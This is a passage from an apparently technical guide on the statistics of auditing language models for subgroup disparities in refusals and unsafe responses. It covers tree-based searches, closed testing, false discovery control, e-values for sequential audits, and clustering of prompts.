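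Lee, Small and Dominici (2018), in *Discovering Effect Modification and Randomization Inference in Air Pollution Studies*, used this approach with 110,091 matched pairs of Medicare patients. One patient in each pair was exposed to more fine-particle pollution than the other. They used a quarter of the pairs to build a tree with seven leaves, and the remaining 82,591 to test the leaves together with five inner nodes. Testing the inner nodes too helps when the tree has split too far, since the separate leaves may then be too small to show an effect.

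These tests compared the effect of pollution in each subgroup with its average effect, not with zero. Pollution raised five-year mortality by an estimated 7.9 percentage points among people over 85 and by 8.0 points among people aged 81–85 with low incomes, both significantly more than average. If a mental health disclosure raises refusals on every topic, an evaluator could use the same kind of test to find topics where it raises them more than average.

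Splitting the sample reduces power. For example, if a subgroup has 54 discordant pairs and version A has a two-thirds chance of being the one that fails in each pair, the exact one-sided test at the 5% level has about 77% power. If half of the pairs go to the search, about 27 remain for the test. Version A must then fail in at least 19 of them for a significant result, because 18 failures would give a p-value of 0.061, and the power drops to 43%. If a quarter of the pairs go to the search, about 40 remain and the power is 66%.

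But a smaller search sample makes the tree worse. Lee and colleagues simulated 2,000 pairs with pass/fail outcomes and an effect of 40 percentage points in one half of the sample and 60 in the other. The table shows how often they detected that the effect varied. The causal tree is an alternative to CART whose splitting rule accounts for the size of the test sample.

| Share of pairs used for the search | CART | Causal tree |
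|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 61% |
| 25% | 69% | 79% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% |

When the effects were 45 and 55 points, no combination detected the difference more than 5% of the time.

An evaluator testing a language model can avoid the loss by running every prompt pair twice. The evaluator grows the tree on the first batch of responses and tests its leaves on the second, so both steps use the whole suite. For 10,000 prompt pairs, this requires 20,000 additional responses and as many labels. That is usually practical when each test is a single response labeled by an automatic judge, but it may not be when people label the responses or each test is a long agent task. In those cases, the tree grown on |Y| is more attractive because it needs only one batch.

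Fresh responses to the same prompts support claims only about those prompts. Suppose that a disclosure always turns an answer into a refusal on 10% of the possible prompts in every language, and always does the reverse on another 10%. No language then has a gap on average. But with 100 prompts in each of ten languages, the language with the most unfavourable selection of prompts will have a gap of about 7 points. A second batch of responses will reproduce that gap exactly, because it comes from the selection of prompts. Rejecting the paired null hypothesis would be correct, since the disclosure does affect some of those prompts, but it would be wrong to conclude that speakers of that language get worse service. That claim needs new prompts, which are the better choice whenever they cost little more than new responses.

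### Groups based on the content of the prompts

Some suites have no useful attributes beyond a few broad categories. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organises a benchmark by the abilities its prompts test. A language model writes a short description of the ability each prompt tests, and a second program converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar descriptions and repeatedly divides the groups, forming a tree whose leaves are single prompts. Finally, a language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.

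On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems in a group on combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% in a group on geometry with trigonometry. For a safety suite, the group descriptions could instead cover the kind of harm a request might cause, or why a harmless request might look dangerous.

To find weaknesses, EvalTree works down from the root and runs a binomial test at each node to check whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a node if accuracy is significantly below the threshold at that node and at all its sufficiently large children. If this holds for only some of the children, it continues down the tree to find a more specific weakness.

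Zeng and colleagues state that they do not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, and they leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but does not set a known limit on them. At the bottom of the tree, where a node's children are too small to test, a single significant result is enough.

Closed testing can provide the missing guarantee. The clustering uses the text of the prompts and not the model's results, so its groups are as valid as a list written in advance. An evaluator could cut the tree at a level that gives, say, a dozen groups of reasonable size, calculate one p-value for each, and apply Hommel's method. The same groups can be used for prompt pairs and for tests against a fixed failure rate.

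The evaluator has to choose the descriptions, the clustering and the level of the cut before looking at any outcomes. Trying several clusterings and keeping the one with the most striking failures would be another uncorrected search. A disparity also may not follow the clusters. If the descriptions ignore language, for example, Hindi and English prompts about the same subject will usually end up in the same group, and a disparity between them will be hard to detect.

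### Searches without prompt pairs

When prompts cannot be paired, there is no |Y| to search, but several programs can search the failures themselves. SliceFinder, from 2019, looks for groups that are easy to describe, have a sufficiently large effect and pass a significance test. One version uses a decision tree, so its groups do not overlap, while another searches combinations of attributes and can return overlapping groups. SliceFinder limits false discoveries through alpha-investing, which uses up a budget for false alarms as the search proceeds. SliceLine, from 2021, is faster, but it ranks groups by a score that combines their size and error rate and does not test whether chance could explain them.

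*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method psychologists use to check whether exam questions are equally difficult for different groups. At each node, it tests whether the model's errors depend on any of the attributes. Debelak offers two tests for this.

The permutation test shuffles group membership, as in the earlier test of the gap between languages. For an attribute with many values, it first sorts the values by their average error and then considers only divisions that follow this order. With seven languages, this leaves six comparisons instead of 63.

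The fluctuation test does not need shuffling. Let $y_i$ be 1 if response i is a failure and 0 otherwise. The program sorts the responses by an attribute, such as prompt length, and adds up their deviations from the overall failure rate:

$$W(t) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt \rfloor}\left(y_{(i)} - \bar y\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. If prompt length makes no difference, the sum stays near zero. If long prompts fail more often, it drops while the program adds the short prompts and returns to zero as it adds the long ones. In large samples, its greatest distance from zero exceeds 1.358 only 5% of the time when the attribute has no effect. For attributes without a natural order, such as language, half of the data determines the order and the other half supplies the test.

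FairTree then applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests at the node. If any result is still significant, it splits the cases in two where the difference is largest and repeats the procedure in each part.

Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine on simulated data with five yes/no attributes. The table shows how often each method flagged at least one attribute when none had any effect.

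| Cases | FairTree, permutation | FairTree, fluctuation | SliceLine, default | SliceLine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

SliceLine's default setting also found nothing when there were real effects. Its tuned setting favoured detection, and gave a false alarm in nearly every small dataset but very few in large ones. SliceLine does not guarantee any error rate, so this is not a malfunction, but it means that a group's appearance in the output is not evidence of a real problem.

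With 500 cases and a moderate effect, the fluctuation test detected the effect in 93.5% of datasets, SliceLine in 33.9% and the permutation test in 9.0%. The fluctuation test's advantage may not carry over to safety evaluations. The effect was a shift in the average error of a numerical score. The fluctuation test used signed errors, while the other two used squared errors, which a small shift barely changes. Pass/fail labels remove this difference, because 0 and 1 stay the same when squared. FairTree can also distinguish a shift in the average from a change in variability, but this is of little use for pass/fail labels, because their failure rate determines their variance.

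FairTree can select the wrong attribute when attributes occur together. In another simulation, errors depended on an essay's topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The fluctuation test always detected a problem but identified the right attribute in only 66% of datasets. If a suite's Hindi prompts are mostly medical, FairTree could attribute a problem with medical questions to Hindi.

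### False claims below the first split

The false-alarm rates in Debelak's table come from datasets with no effects at all. They therefore show only weak control.

FairTree applies the Bonferroni correction separately at each node, so after a correct first split, the correction no longer covers the whole tree. As in root-down testing, false claims can accumulate across the unaffected branches. With four such branches, the chance of at least one false split can reach 18.5%. Debelak's simulations did not measure this error rate, and neither did his example with census data, which ranks the attributes by their p-values in the whole dataset instead of testing again inside each branch.

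A stricter level at each node would not fully solve the problem. FairTree uses the outcomes to choose the first split, so the cases in each branch are no longer an ordinary sample. Suppose that failures are common, by chance, just above a certain prompt length. A split at that length puts all of them among the shortest prompts in one branch, where a second test may wrongly flag them as another pattern.

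Selective inference deals with this by accounting for the search in the p-value. Nakamura developed an exact test of this kind for CART trees with pass/fail outcomes. For each split CART selects, the test considers other ways of distributing the same number of failures among the cases at that node, keeping only those that would have led CART to the same split and the same path from the root. The p-value depends on how extreme the observed difference is among these arrangements. There are usually too many to list, so a computer samples them by repeatedly swapping a failure with a success and undoing any swap that would change the path.

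The guarantee applies to one node at a time. But a tree with three levels of splits has at most seven splitting nodes, and each test's error limit holds whatever path led to its node. Comparing every p-value with 0.05/7 therefore gives strong control over the whole tree.

The main problem is low power. Nakamura simulated 400 cases in which two groups at the third level had failure rates of 10% and 50%. When CART reached a suitable node, the test rejected at the 5% level in 51–71% of datasets, depending on whether the attributes were correlated. But CART often didn't reach one, so only 11–21% of all datasets led to a detection. Dividing the 5% level by seven would reduce the detection rate further.

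Rejection is also evidence only against the null hypothesis that all cases at the node have the same probability of failure. That hypothesis is reasonable if the evaluator draws prompts independently from a large pool, because the difficulty of each prompt is then part of the random draw. For a fixed suite, it is almost certainly false even before testing, because some prompts are harder than others.

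Neufeld and colleagues provide a similar test and confidence intervals for numerical outcomes that follow a bell curve. In their simulations, ordinary 95% intervals for the difference between two second-level branches contained the true difference only 41% of the time, while their selective intervals contained it 95% of the time. But the selective intervals can be extremely wide when a small change in the data would produce a different tree.

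Their reanalysis of a study on portion sizes shows how much evidence a selective test can discard. CART first split the participants by a hunger score, with a selective p-value of 0.44. A conditional inference tree chose the same split with a p-value below 0.001. This kind of tree tests each attribute for an association with the outcome and corrects for the number of attributes before selecting a split point. Its p-value is therefore strong evidence that calorie intake was related to hunger, while the selective test gave little evidence that intake differed between the groups on either side of that particular score.

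### Decoy properties

Repantis and colleagues calibrate their search with decoys. The evaluator starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, the evaluator calculates the difference in error rates between examples with and without each property. To make a decoy, a computer shuffles one property's labels among the examples, so any association between the decoy and the errors is due to chance.

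Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) and D(τ) be the numbers of real properties and decoys whose differences are at least that large. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}.$$

The procedure uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then confirms a property only if the difference in the holdout set is in the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

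The decoys worked well when the pattern was obvious. In one audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. It made errors on 65.0% of the questions that required a longer chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. The procedure confirmed six properties, five of them variations on this difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate, selected the same six from ordinary permutation p-values.

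When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, the decoy method raised false alarms more often than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method. With the 41 properties and 100 decoys from their question-answering audit, at least one property passed the discovery step in 23.0% of simulations, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. At least one also passed the holdout check in 8.5% of simulations, compared with 1.4%.

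Most of the 23.0% arises because the estimated share of false findings is zero whenever no decoy reaches the threshold, however weak the evidence. A real property therefore passes if its difference is larger than every decoy's. If the 41 real differences and 100 decoy differences were independent draws from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a real property with probability 41/141, or 29%. Increasing the number of decoys to 1,000 lowered the false-alarm rates to 9.8% for discovery and 3.7% after the holdout check.

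The procedure also needs large differences. With that audit's sample sizes, error rates had to differ by 46 to 47 percentage points for it to confirm a real pattern 80% of the time.

For properties fixed in advance, decoys seem unnecessary. An evaluator can calculate a permutation p-value for each property and apply Holm's method, which gives strong control however the properties overlap. Repantis and colleagues also compared each difference with the largest difference in each shuffled dataset, which confirmed three properties in the audit of linked tables. This method resembles submax, but shuffling the errors across the whole dataset assumes that no property matters. They point out that strong control would require further conditions.

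### Matching the method to the evaluation

The table assumes that the evaluator wants to make claims about specific subgroups with strong control of the familywise error rate.

| Situation | Method | What the search may use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs, with a few attributes likely to matter separately | Submax with closed testing | No outcomes | Dilutes disparities confined to a combination of attributes |
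| Prompt pairs with many attributes, and expensive responses or labels | Tree grown on \|Y\|, then closed testing | Size of the differences | Can miss small disparities and merge opposite ones |
| Prompt pairs with cheap responses and labels, and claims only about these prompts | Signed tree, then closed testing on a second batch of responses | All outcomes in the first batch | Twice as many responses and labels |
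| Many prompts, and claims about requests beyond the suite | Signed tree on one part, then closed testing on the other | All outcomes in the first part | Fewer pairs for the tests |
| Prompts without informative attributes | Groups from EvalTree, then closed testing | Text of the prompts | Groups may not follow the disparities |
| No pairs, but a fixed list of yes/no properties | Permutation tests with Holm's method | No outcomes | Cannot find properties missing from the list |
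| No pairs, and no possibility of collecting more data | CART with Nakamura's test, corrected for the number of possible splits | All outcomes | Very low power |
| No pairs, but new prompts are available | FairTree or SliceLine, then closed testing on the new prompts | All outcomes in the original suite | A second suite |

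## Choosing which errors to limit and over which set of claims

Closed testing limits the chance of making even one false claim. This protection reduces statistical power, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how people will use the claims.

### One false claim or a small share of them

Suppose a published audit claims that a model gives dangerous help more often in Hindi than in other languages. The developer may delay the Hindi release or tighten the model's filters for Hindi. If the disparity arose by chance, the delay was pointless, and the stricter filters will block more harmless requests from Hindi speakers, whom the audit was supposed to protect. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, cite regulatory and organisational costs as a reason for strict error control when an audit formally declares a violation.

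Limiting the false discovery rate offers less protection here, because the limit applies to the list of claims as a whole, while readers often act on a single claim. With G subgroups, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/G, then rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

Suppose that 90 of 100 subgroups have very large disparities, and the other ten, all about medical questions, have none. The method will then reject any hypothesis with a p-value up to about 0.0455. If the p-values are independent, it makes at least one false claim about medical questions 37% of the time. The false discovery rate for the whole list is only 0.5%, but that doesn't help a hospital that reads only the medical claims. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) warns that the false discovery rate among claims selected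 from such a list can exceed the limit set for the whole list. Familywise error control still holds after selection, because a list without false claims has none in any part of it.

The argument against familywise control is that it misses real harm when an audit covers many subgroups. Suppose that 30 of 100 subgroups have a disparity, and that each subgroup has 54 discordant pairs. In the affected subgroups, version A has a two-thirds chance of being the version that fails in each pair. A single test at the 5% level would detect such a disparity 77% of the time. Holm's method would detect each one only about 16% of the time, so it would find about five of the 30. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would find 13 or 14, with fewer than one false claim on average. An audit using Holm's method would therefore wrongly suggest that most of the affected users face no disparity.

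Defenders of familywise control can reply that evaluators don't have to test 100 subgroups. The tree in the earthquake study reduced 360 types of people to three groups, and with so few tests the two standards give similar results. In the earlier example with four subgroups, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would yield three claims of disparity, while closed testing with Simes' test yielded two. But a tree can also merge affected and unaffected groups, so testing fewer groups may mean making less specific claims.

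The argument from costly action is also weaker if the evaluators check claims before publishing them, because a false claim then does little damage. Testing the flagged subgroups on new prompts would expose most false alarms, but subgroups missed in the first stage wouldn't be tested again. It therefore seems best to control the false discovery rate when deciding which subgroups to examine further, and the familywise error rate on the new prompts when deciding which claims to publish. If the evaluators can't collect new prompts, the published claims have to rest on the first results, and the case for familywise control is stronger.

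### False discovery control for subgroups found in the data

*False discovery rate control for effect modification in observational studies* (Karmakar, Heller and Small, 2018) shows how to limit the false discovery rate for subgroups that researchers choose after looking at matched pairs. The method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to one p-value per subgroup. The paper uses it to study smoking and lead levels in the blood.

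Gui and colleagues also reject familywise control for large numbers of subgroups, because guarding against even one false claim can leave very few findings. But they object that the method of Karmakar and colleagues does not let researchers revise their choices after seeing part of the results, and that its p-values are coarse for small subgroups, as in the earlier case of four discordant pairs.

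Their alternative hides only part of the evidence about direction. In its simplest form, without hidden bias, it works as follows:

1. In each subgroup, select one pair by the size of its difference and hide its sign.
2. Train a prediction model to guess the hidden signs from the attributes, the sizes of the differences and all the other signs.
3. Remove the subgroup that seems least likely to have a positive hidden sign, reveal that sign to the prediction model, and update the model.
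4. Let P and N be the numbers of remaining subgroups with positive and negative hidden signs. Stop when (1 + N)/P is at most α, and report the P positive subgroups. Otherwise, return to step 3.

An unaffected subgroup is as likely to have a negative hidden sign as a positive one, so N indicates how many of the P positive subgroups are false findings. Even if N is zero, the formula requires P to be at least 20 to reach a 5% limit, so a tree with five leaves could never produce a finding. Gui and colleagues reduce this problem with an additional calibration step, but the method is best suited to audits with dozens of small subgroups.

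In the simulations, each treated person had three matched controls, and the analysis allowed for considerable hidden bias. With five matched sets per subgroup, the new method detected about 70% of the affected subgroups, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method detected almost none. Benjamini–Hochberg became competitive only when subgroups had more than 15 matched sets.

Gui and colleagues also studied whether college raised the wages of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. When they assumed no hidden bias, their method found an effect in all 25 subgroups, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method found one in 19. When they allowed hidden bias to double the odds of attending college, the counts were 25 and 10. They point out that a single matched set with a positive effect makes a whole subgroup count as affected, so it is unsurprising that nearly every broad subgroup qualifies. Likewise,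 a single prompt pair with a positive effect makes a whole subgroup of prompt pairs count as affected.

### Counting the real disparities in a chosen set

Goeman and Solari let evaluators choose any set of subgroups after seeing the results, and then use closed testing to calculate how many of them must have a real disparity. For a chosen set R, the lower bound is

$$d(R) = |R| - \max\{|J| : J \subseteq R \text{ and closed testing does not reject } H_J\}.$$

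The maximum is zero if closed testing rejects every intersection within R. With probability at least 95%, closed testing rejects no true intersection hypothesis. In that case, the unaffected subgroups in R form one of the sets J that it does not reject, so their number is at most the maximum. The bounds for all possible sets are then correct at once, so an evaluator can look at every bound before choosing a set.

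Closed testing can produce findings even when no individual result is significant. Goeman and Solari give an example with p-values of 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. Using Fisher's test, closed testing rejects no individual hypothesis, but it rejects every intersection of three or more hypotheses and every pair except the last two. We can therefore conclude that at least one of the first two effects is real, and at least two of the first three. In a safety audit, such a result could justify more testing of the first three subgroups without showing that any particular one has a problem.

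In a larger example, 16 possible side effects of a drug had p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. Neither a standard familywise method nor the Benjamini–Hochberg method found any side effects. The lower bound showed that at least five of the ten with the smallest p-values were real. It also showed that at least one of three digestive problems was real, even though a researcher might have picked out that group only after seeing the results. These bounds used Fisher's test, which assumes independence, and Goeman and Solari acknowledge that this assumption is disputable here.

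The evaluator must still list all candidate subgroups before seeing the directions of the differences, and a longer list can weaken the bounds. In another example, Goeman and Solari asked which of ten body measurements help to predict weight. An automatic procedure selected four, and closed testing gave a lower bound of one relevant measurement among them. If the family had contained only those four from the start, the bound would have been two.

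### Flagging a group and certifying a small disparity

Controlling the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate does not show that a subgroup without a significant result is treated equally. The table shows three audits of a single subgroup, in which the evaluator will tolerate a gap of up to 3 percentage points. The intervals are 90% confidence intervals, so each end has a 5% error rate.

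| Prompt pairs | Only A fails | Only B fails | One-sided p-value | Gap in failure rates | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.0 points | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| 3,000 | 95 | 85 | 0.25 | 0.3 points | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 120 | 60 | below 0.001 | 2.0 points | 1.3 to 2.7 |

The first two audits have the same p-value, but only the second is good evidence that the gap is below 3 points. The first is compatible with both no gap and a gap of 5 points. The third finds a clear gap, but it is within the tolerance.

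*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes certifying fairness when the confidence interval includes zero. Under that rule, the first audit would earn a certificate and the third would not. Developers could also improve their chances of certification by testing fewer prompts, because small samples produce wide intervals that usually include zero. A certificate should instead require the upper end of the interval to be below a tolerance the evaluator chose in advance.

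*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) extends this idea to many groups at once. It defines a group's disparity as its average outcome minus a target, such as the average for everyone. For prompt pairs, the outcome could be the difference between the two versions, with a target of zero. The method redraws the sample many times, each time recording the largest deviation across all groups between a group's redrawn disparity and its original one. The 95th percentile of these deviations, scaled for group size, determines the width of the bounds.

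This use of the bootstrap avoids the earlier problem with the gap between the best and worst languages, because it measures each group's deviation from its own estimate. In large samples, all the bounds are correct together 95% of the time. An evaluator can then flag every group whose lower bound is above the tolerance and certify every group whose upper bound is below it. Covering more groups makes the bounds wider. If the third audit in the table were one of ten subgroups, a Bonferroni correction would raise its upper bound from 2.7 to 3.1 points, and the evaluator could no longer certify it.

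The method needs a random sample of cases, and its guarantee is only approximate when the sample is small. In simulations by Cherian and Candès, bounds with a nominal level of 90% were all correct in 82–84% of repetitions with samples of 100 cases, and in 88–91% with samples of 1,600.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they use familywise control for certificates and false discovery control for flags. They applied this to COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, they flagged those whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Treating the two errors differently makes sense for an internal review, because flagged groups are examined further and certified groups are not. For a public accusation,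 the consequences that Tang and colleagues describe favour stricter control of flags as well. They accept more false alarms near the tolerance only for early screening.

Tests against a tolerance also need a different way to choose subgroups. Hiding the signs of the differences works because an unaffected pair's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, but even a tolerable gap makes one sign more likely. For example, if version B never fails, every discordant pair is a failure of A, so a tree that separates subgroups by discordance also separates them by the size of the gap. The leaves with little discordance will look safer than they are. For certificates, the evaluator should define the subgroups in advance or test them on new data.

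### Which claims belong to one family

A 5% error limit means little unless the evaluator states which claims it covers. Suppose an audit tests three models for unsafe compliance and over-refusal in five subgroups each, giving 30 null hypotheses. If all 30 form one family, Holm's method can reject a hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/30 = 0.0017. If each combination of model and failure type is a separate family, that threshold rises to 0.05/5 = 0.01. But if the six families are independent and no disparities exist, the chance of at least one false claim in the audit can reach 26%.

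The family should contain all the claims from which a reader or the evaluator might pick the most striking. If the headline will name the worst of the three models, choosing that model involves a search across all three, so the claims about them belong in one family. If each developer receives a separate report and decides only about its own model, separate families are reasonable. When either unsafe compliance or over-refusal could block a release, claims about both belong in the same family.

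Testing the hypotheses in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% among them. The evaluator ranks them in advance, tests the first at the full 5% level, and continues at that level until a test fails to reject. The evaluator can make a false claim only by rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. This procedure is equivalent to closed testing with a local test that uses only the highest-ranked hypothesis in each intersection.

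The order greatly affects the result. Suppose three models have p-values of 0.030, 0.040 and 0.200. Testing them in that order gives two claims, whereas Holm's method gives none because 0.030 is above 0.0167. If the model with p = 0.200 comes first, the evaluator must stop immediately, even if the next p-value is 0.0001. A fixed order works best when one kind of harm clearly matters most or when earlier data show where a disparity is likely.

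Each new release adds hypotheses. An evaluator who tests 20 releases at 5% each has a 64% chance of making at least one false claim if the tests are independent and no disparities exist. The evaluator could keep the total at 5% forever, for example by using 2.5% for the first release and halving the level each time, but the tenth release would then get only 0.005%. A separate family for each release is more practical when each release replaces the last and people decide about one release at a time. A claim that compares releases, such as "the third release was the least fair", needs a joint family that covers all of them.

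### Audits that continue after the first results

Many evaluators look at the results as they go, add prompts where the model seems weak, and stop when the evidence seems convincing. Ordinary p-values no longer limit the rate of false alarms when testing is done this way. Someone who recalculates the p-value after every new pair and keeps going long enough will get a result below 0.05 even if there is no disparity.

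E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis. For prompt pairs, the evaluator could multiply this amount by 4/3 whenever only version A fails and by 2/3 whenever only version B fails. Under the null hypothesis, both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected amount remains 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the amount ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the evaluator can check after every pair and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the amount reaches 20.

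With this freedom, the gambler needs eleven failures of A in a row to reach 20, whereas five are enough for a planned one-sided test. If A fails in two-thirds of the discordant pairs, the gambler needs about 55 such pairs on average, although a particular audit may need many more. The bet remains valid even if the evaluator writes each new prompt by hand after seeing earlier results, because under the paired null hypothesis the two versions are equivalent on every prompt. That hypothesis must then cover all the prompts the evaluator might add.

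In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use bets for audits without prompt pairs. At each step, an auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a random prompt from it, and scores the response. The null hypothesis is that every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5% of all prompts, meets a minimum average score.

Suppose the standard is 90% safe responses, and the auditor bets that the true rate in the chosen subgroups is 70%. An unsafe response multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a safe one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. If the auditor has found a subgroup with 30% unsafe responses, the money reaches 20 after just over 20 prompts on average. More advanced versions adjust the bet to the failures seen so far and keep some money in reserve while the auditor is still searching.

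In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could reject the null hypothesis after 15–25 observations. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor given only the text of the queries, without their categories, learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

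The audit can also end with a pass, which requires rejecting a second null hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues define this hypothesis as the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a set budget of prompts and then keep sampling from failing subgroups. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out. The probability of a false conclusion about either hypothesis is at most 5%. But a pass only shows that this auditor did not succeed. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed models that had a failing subgroup. A pass supports a claim about all large subgroups only if the auditor would eventually find any failure that exists.

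A failed audit likewise shows only that at least one sufficiently large subgroup falls below the standard. It does not identify which one, because the money comes from bets on several subgroups. To make claims about particular subgroups, an evaluator can list them in advance and keep a separate e-value for each. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other, so it can serve as the local test in closed testing.

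Suppose five subgroups have e-values of 120, 30, 1, 0.5 and 0. Every average that includes the first subgroup is above 20, so the evaluator can claim a disparity there. The second subgroup would pass a single test, but its average with the third is 15.5, so closed testing does not reject the second subgroup's null hypothesis.

More data can undo such a claim. If more prompts reduced the first e-value from 120 to 60, the average of it and the three smallest e-values would be about 15. The evaluator may stop testing a subgroup and keep its current e-value, but may not return to an earlier, higher one. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show that using each subgroup's highest e-value so far can break both familywise and false discovery control. In their example with two true null hypotheses, the error rate was about 8% above its limit (1.08α).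 One possible correction replaces the highest e-value E with √E − 1, but a subgroup then needs a highest e-value of 441 to reach 20.

Results in one subgroup can also predict results in another. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that e-values that are valid separately can become invalid if the evaluator uses one subgroup's data to decide when to stop testing another. For example, if an evaluator tests Hindi prompts before their English translations, the Hindi failures may predict the English ones. Using fresh conversations prevents the model from remembering earlier prompts, but it does not remove this connection.

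E-values also let an evaluator choose between familywise and false discovery control after seeing the results. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) extends closed testing so that the same e-values produce both kinds of lists. An evaluator could publish a short list under familywise control inside a longer, more tentative list under false discovery control. The evaluator could also report the longer list only if it contains at least ten subgroups, and the familywise list otherwise. The 5% limit then applies on average over both outcomes, not separately to the audits that end with one particular list.

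## Dependent prompts and unrepresentative suites

McNemar's test assumes that discordant pairs are independent. But a suite may contain ten translations of one question, or fifty requests built from one template, and the results for these are not always independent. The suite may also differ from the requests that users send. How much either problem matters depends on what the evaluator wants to make a claim about.

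### Claims about the suite and claims about new requests

An evaluation's results depend on chance in both the model's sampling of responses and the evaluator's choice of prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. According to *New Report*, a summary of their work by the US standards institute NIST, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, because conclusions about the wider set are also subject to chance in the choice of questions.

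For prompt pairs, the null hypothesis for the claim about the suite, $H_S$, is that both versions of every prompt in the subgroup have the same distribution of outcomes. If the model samples each response independently, related prompts cause no problem, because the template is fixed and only the sampling is random. Under $H_S$, each discordant pair is then equally likely to go either way, independently of the others.

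Related prompts become a problem when the claim covers requests that are not in the suite. Under the population null hypothesis, for every combination of attributes in the subgroup, a newly drawn request is as likely to fail only in version A as only in version B. With pass/fail outcomes and independently drawn prompts, McNemar's test and the tree grown on |Y| also work for this hypothesis. But if one template happens to make a mental health disclosure very prominent, it could raise refusals in all fifty of its requests. Another wording might have had the opposite effect, so the fifty requests are closer to one observation than to fifty.

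### How much information a cluster contains

Test cases that share a source, such as a template or the original of a translation, form a cluster. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With n cases in clusters of m, the effective sample size is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. If clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. In an example from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), clusters of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the suite's effective size is only 29%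 of its nominal size.

The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of a set of rules, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each rule. This reduces the effective sample size to about 130 and widens the 95% confidence interval for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

The table adds three evaluations with more moderate clustering. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors with and without adjusting for clustering for MGSM, a set of maths problems in ten languages, and for DROP, which asks several questions about each reading passage. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the adjusted standard error to the unadjusted one.

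| Evaluation | Shared source | Cases | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 2,400 | 5.9 | 407 |
| MGSM | Original maths problem | 2,500 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| DROP | Reading passage | 9,622 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |

Correcting for the number of tests does not correct for clustering. In the four-model simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Bonferroni's correction lowered the familywise error rate from 0.192 to 0.042. On real data from six models, only three of five significant differences remained significant after the correction. In a second simulation, with 250 clusters of 8 to 24 questions, the clustered standard error averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one in three settings, with the largest ratio where clustering was strongest.

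If a two-sided test uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.4, its 5% error rate is really 16%. With ten independent subgroups, Bonferroni's correction would still leave a 37% chance of at least one false claim, because the p-values it corrects are too small.

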